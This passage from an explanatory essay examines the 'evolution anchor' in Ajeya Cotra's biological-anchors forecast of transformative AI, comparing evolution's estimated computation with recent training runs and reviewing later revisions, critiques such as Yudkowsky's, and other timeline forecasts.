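| Language, mathematics and programming (Grok 4) | 5×10^26 | 2×10^14 | Network layout, human text, tasks with checkable answers |

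Evolution selected the same animals for sight, movement, digestion and everything else, so it would be unfair to attribute all of its computation to each ability. But even if walking accounted for only a billionth of the total, evolution would have used over 10^15 times as much computation on it as the training run did. No way of dividing the total is likely to eliminate that difference.

What people supplied matters more. Cotra's observation holds best for walking, because the controllers learned from simulated trial and error. Researchers who start with a suitable body and a good simulator can clearly train a controller for walking without searching as evolution did. But evolution also had to produce the legs and a way to grow them from a single cell.

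The computation totals for sight and language cover only what it took to copy part of evolution's results from captions and text written by people whose brains had already evolved. They don't measure how much computation it would take to produce either ability without that data.

Comparing abilities one at a time overstates how closely trained networks match animals. A honeybee flies in gusty wind, lands on moving flowers, remembers which ones had nectar and finds its way home. Different machines can do versions of most of these things, but no trained system does all of them in the wild using as little energy as a bee.

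Cotra's evolution anchor also assumes that developers have to train the ability to learn complicated new skills efficiently, which none of the runs in the table tested. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing it. In 2020, Cotra treated the lack of networks that could learn new games quickly as evidence, and Astra's scores further weaken that evidence. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, and no one has yet shown a robot learning an unfamiliar household job as quickly as a person does.

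## What this means for forecasts of human-level AI

Cotra's 2020 report, the best-known forecast to use an estimate of evolution's computation, predicts when transformative AI will arrive. She defined transformative AI on the podcast AXRP (2021) as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. In the report, she describes such a change as the world economy's growth rate rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. Because the definition is based on impact, an AI system could meet it without matching people at everything.

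### How the evolution estimate enters the forecast

According to Epoch AI's guide to the forecast, Cotra first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. She then estimates when a developer could afford that much, as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve.

For the first part, Cotra considers six hypotheses and gives each a probability of being roughly right.

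| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A person's brain activity up to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, short tests | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with tests of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with tests of years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
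| Network, medium tests | The same large network, with tests of hours to days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Network, long tests | The same large network, with tests of months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough, and about an 80% chance that the long-test network or something that needs less computation would be. The 10% for evolution is the difference between the two, which is the chance that developers would need roughly as much computation as evolution used.

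Besides the animal abilities that networks have already matched, she supported the 90% by pointing out that 10^41 FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford in 2020. Experts who doubt that machine learning will lead to transformative AI are rarely thinking about training runs that large, so their doubts are weak evidence that such a run would fail. She could understand someone choosing 75% instead of 90%, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50% or less.

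In the remaining 10% of cases, she assumes that nobody develops transformative AI this century. Overall, the report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten.

### If the estimate is wrong

Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that selection effects could raise the evolution figure by up to six orders of magnitude. An error of that size would hardly change Cotra's median date.

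According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the chance of transformative AI would not reach 50% until about 2090 if the evolution hypothesis were certain to be right. By 2052 the hypothesis therefore contributes less than half of its 10 percentage points, or under 5 points of the total 50% chance. If a higher figure removed that whole contribution, the chance by 2052 would still be above 45%, and the median would be only a few years later.

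Someone could also drop the hypothesis and divide its weight proportionally among the others. The chance by 2052 would be between 50% and 56%, moving the median at most about three years earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, cut the weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, and that changes the median even less.

The figure matters much more to people who use it as an upper bound. Sempere found the evolution anchor persuasive because, whatever he thinks of the other hypotheses, he accepts that as much computation as evolution used would probably be enough. He thinks leaving out the environment weakens this argument. Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the method he has heard, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it for the limits it puts on the date.

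Evolution's total computation can set a latest date for human-level AI only if someone can eventually afford that much. In 2020, about a million dollars bought 10^23 FLOP. Cotra assumes that computation will become at most a million times cheaper, and that spending on one project will reach at most 1% of US economic output. Under those assumptions, a project late in the century could buy roughly 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of evolution's total. Evolution's total comes within reach in her model only because she also assumes that better algorithms could cut the requirement by up to five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP.

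If the true ceiling is 10^47, the same improvements reduce it to 10^42, ten million times what a developer could buy. Cotra's range of uncertainty would still leave some chance of success this century, though well below 50%. A sceptic who relied on the evolution argument alone would lose most of their reason to expect transformative AI by 2100.

### Extrapolating to 10^41 FLOP

Recent growth has been much faster than Cotra expected. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5×10^26 FLOP, is from September 2025 and is still the largest in its published figures. Evolution's total is 2×10^14 times larger. If the largest training run grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years needed to close the gap is

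log(2×10^14) / log(*g*).

In recent years, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 20 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the gap closes in 12 years. The table also includes the somewhat slower rates that Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data.

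| Growth per year | What it includes | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | Computation | 26 | 2051 |
| 5-fold | Computation | 20 | 2046 |
| 10.7-fold | Computation and algorithms | 14 | 2039 |
| 15-fold | Computation and algorithms | 12 | 2037 |

Companies have released newer models without saying how much computation they used to train them. Even a training run that used ten times as much computation as Grok 4's would shorten the 20 years by less than a year and a half.

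Growth in computation will almost certainly slow long before 2046. Seven more years of fivefold annual growth would bring a training run to 4×10^31 FLOP. At the 10^12 FLOP per joule assumed earlier for a data centre, that would use more than a third of the electricity the world generates in a year. Chips will become more efficient, but their efficiency probably won't grow fivefold a year. Some of the recent growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects little benefit from runs of more than nine months. Most of the rest came from larger budgets, which can't keep growing faster than the economy forever.

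The trend in algorithms is even harder to extend. Researchers measure it by how much less computation a new method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, usually at recognising images or predicting text. If efficiency tripled every year for twelve years, it would grow about 500,000-fold, which is more than Cotra's limit of 100,000 for the evolution hypothesis. Nobody knows whether gains on that scale are possible. Better methods for language models also don't necessarily reduce the computation needed to evolve a population of simple nervous systems.

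Better learning algorithms would help even less with a simulated environment, because more efficient networks don't reduce the computation it needs. Suppose the environment takes only 1% as much computation as the brains, or 10^39 FLOP. If available computation grows fivefold each year, a developer would need almost 18 years to be able to run the environment alone, so most of the eight years saved by better algorithms would be lost. Fewer generations or a simpler world would help, but progress on language models is no evidence that either would be enough.

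These dates therefore depend on two trends continuing for much longer than anyone has reason to expect. They also aren't estimates of when a rerun of evolution could finish, because its generations would still have to run one after another.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040, partly because deep learning had kept improving with scale, without a major counterexample. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that built on hers and added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

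In 2025 John Crox checked the assumptions in Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI.

Most of the error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 200%. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed it would take two to three years or slightly longer to halve for a transformative task. She reasoned that researchers can improve directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could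 yet measure progress on a transformative task. Later research found that progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task, and that it is faster on hard tasks, where easy improvements remain. Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithmic progress less than any other part of her model.

The error in the growth rate matters because it compounds each year. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, training computation would take about 21 years to reach the 3×10^34 FLOP of her most heavily weighted hypothesis if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but only 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year. So the wrong growth rate distorted the forecast far more than a wrong estimate of evolution's computation could have.

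Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. This seems to be a mistake, though 10^45 happens to be Erdil's estimate from sunlight. The difference doesn't affect Alexander's argument, because he says the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, so keeping only the network with medium tests would leave the result almost unchanged.

His claim that recent progress has ruled out the short-test hypothesis is less convincing. His evidence is that AI agents can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 were approaching tasks that take a day, according to METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. But the length of Cotra's tests concerns how a network is trained, and the short-test hypothesis allows for a network trained on short tests to do long jobs afterwards.

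It is also too early to reject that hypothesis on the grounds that transformative AI hasn't arrived. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the median for the lifetime hypothesis, so that median looks too low, but it is only about a hundredth of the median for short tests.

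Alexander concludes that the framework was sound and that one badly estimated number made its forecast wrong. Some readers thought this was too generous. They argued that averaging several guesses reduces error only if each guess has some connection to the answer, and they saw no such connection between the activity of nematodes and the computation needed to build AI. They also thought a forecast should be judged by whether it was right, however careful its reasoning. But because Cotra published her inputs separately, others could find the faulty one and see how correcting it changed the forecast, which they couldn't have done if she had given only a date.

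The corrected model's new date of 2030 agrees with what many people in the field now expect, but this is still weak evidence because nobody yet knows whether they are right. Cotra's original forecast also understated the uncertainty in its date. Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022 that it treated important trends, including progress in algorithms, as single numbers instead of ranges.

### Yudkowsky's objection

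Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that evolved and engineered systems use resources so differently that we can't predict how much one needs from how much the other needs. For example, it would have been absurd to predict that human-level AI would arrive once computers could draw 20 watts, as a brain does.

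He also expected progress to depend on new kinds of algorithm, which nobody can predict by extrapolating from old ones. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, answered people by following simple scripts, and no amount of computing power would have turned it into GPT-3. Ahuja and Schmidt report Shulman's reply that progress in AI software has mostly depended on hardware. If researchers find good algorithms soon after they have computers fast enough to run them, the amount of computation can still help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

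A later criticism by David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander passes on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, supports Yudkowsky on one point. Cotra estimated how much less efficient an AI system would be than a brain by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observes that most of these comparisons have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, so they would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, despite very different algorithms.

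Yudkowsky's objection is strong against using evolution's total computation as an estimate. By Cotra's figures, all the animals on Earth perform as much computation in 50 seconds as it took to train Grok 4. If computation measured progress along evolution's path, Grok 4 should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons. The objection is weaker against using the total as an upper limit, which doesn't assume that engineers will use computation as evolution did. But such a high limit gives almost no information about when a better method will succeed.

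Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did. He accepted an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, though not entirely seriously. Most forecasts have since moved towards his, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the new paradigm he expected has not appeared. Instead, existing methods improved faster than Cotra had predicted.

The readers who disagreed with Alexander think one recent change does count as a new paradigm. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. They noted that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. Others answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Whether the change is a new paradigm depends partly on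 the definition, but it shows that training computation alone is no longer a good measure of progress.

### Forecasts with different definitions

In February 2026, Alexander put current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. The dates vary partly because people are forecasting different things.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, forecasts of human-level AI depended heavily on how the question was worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two events should therefore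 be close together.

Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus predict when an AI system will first pass a fixed set of tests. These include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person, and assembling a model car from instructions. The median forecast has been in the early 2030s.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Middle date | Use of evolution's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
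| Cotra, 2020 | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2052 | One of six hypotheses, with 10% weight |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same | 2040 | A small part of the same framework |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 2043 | Indirect, through Cotra's framework |
| Crox's correction of Davidson, 2025 | The same | 2030 | Indirect, through Cotra's framework |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | None required |
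| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to automate every occupation | 2116 | None required |
| Metaculus | A system that passes the fixed tests | Early 2030s | None required |

Individual researchers and forecasters may have evolution in mind when they choose a date. Cotra's report was once very influential. In a survey that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, it was the second most common source people relied on for their timelines, after their own view of how AI works. By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt thought the report had become less important, because forecasters could extrapolate from what AI systems were able to do. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, relied heavily on METR's trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete.

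The dates before 2050 would change little if evolution had performed a million times more computation than Cotra estimated. The difference would matter only to people who expect current methods to fail and think a search on evolution's scale would have to replace them. On Cotra's assumptions about prices and budgets, they should expect to wait until about 2090 for an even chance of success, and considerably longer if her estimate of evolution's computation is too low.
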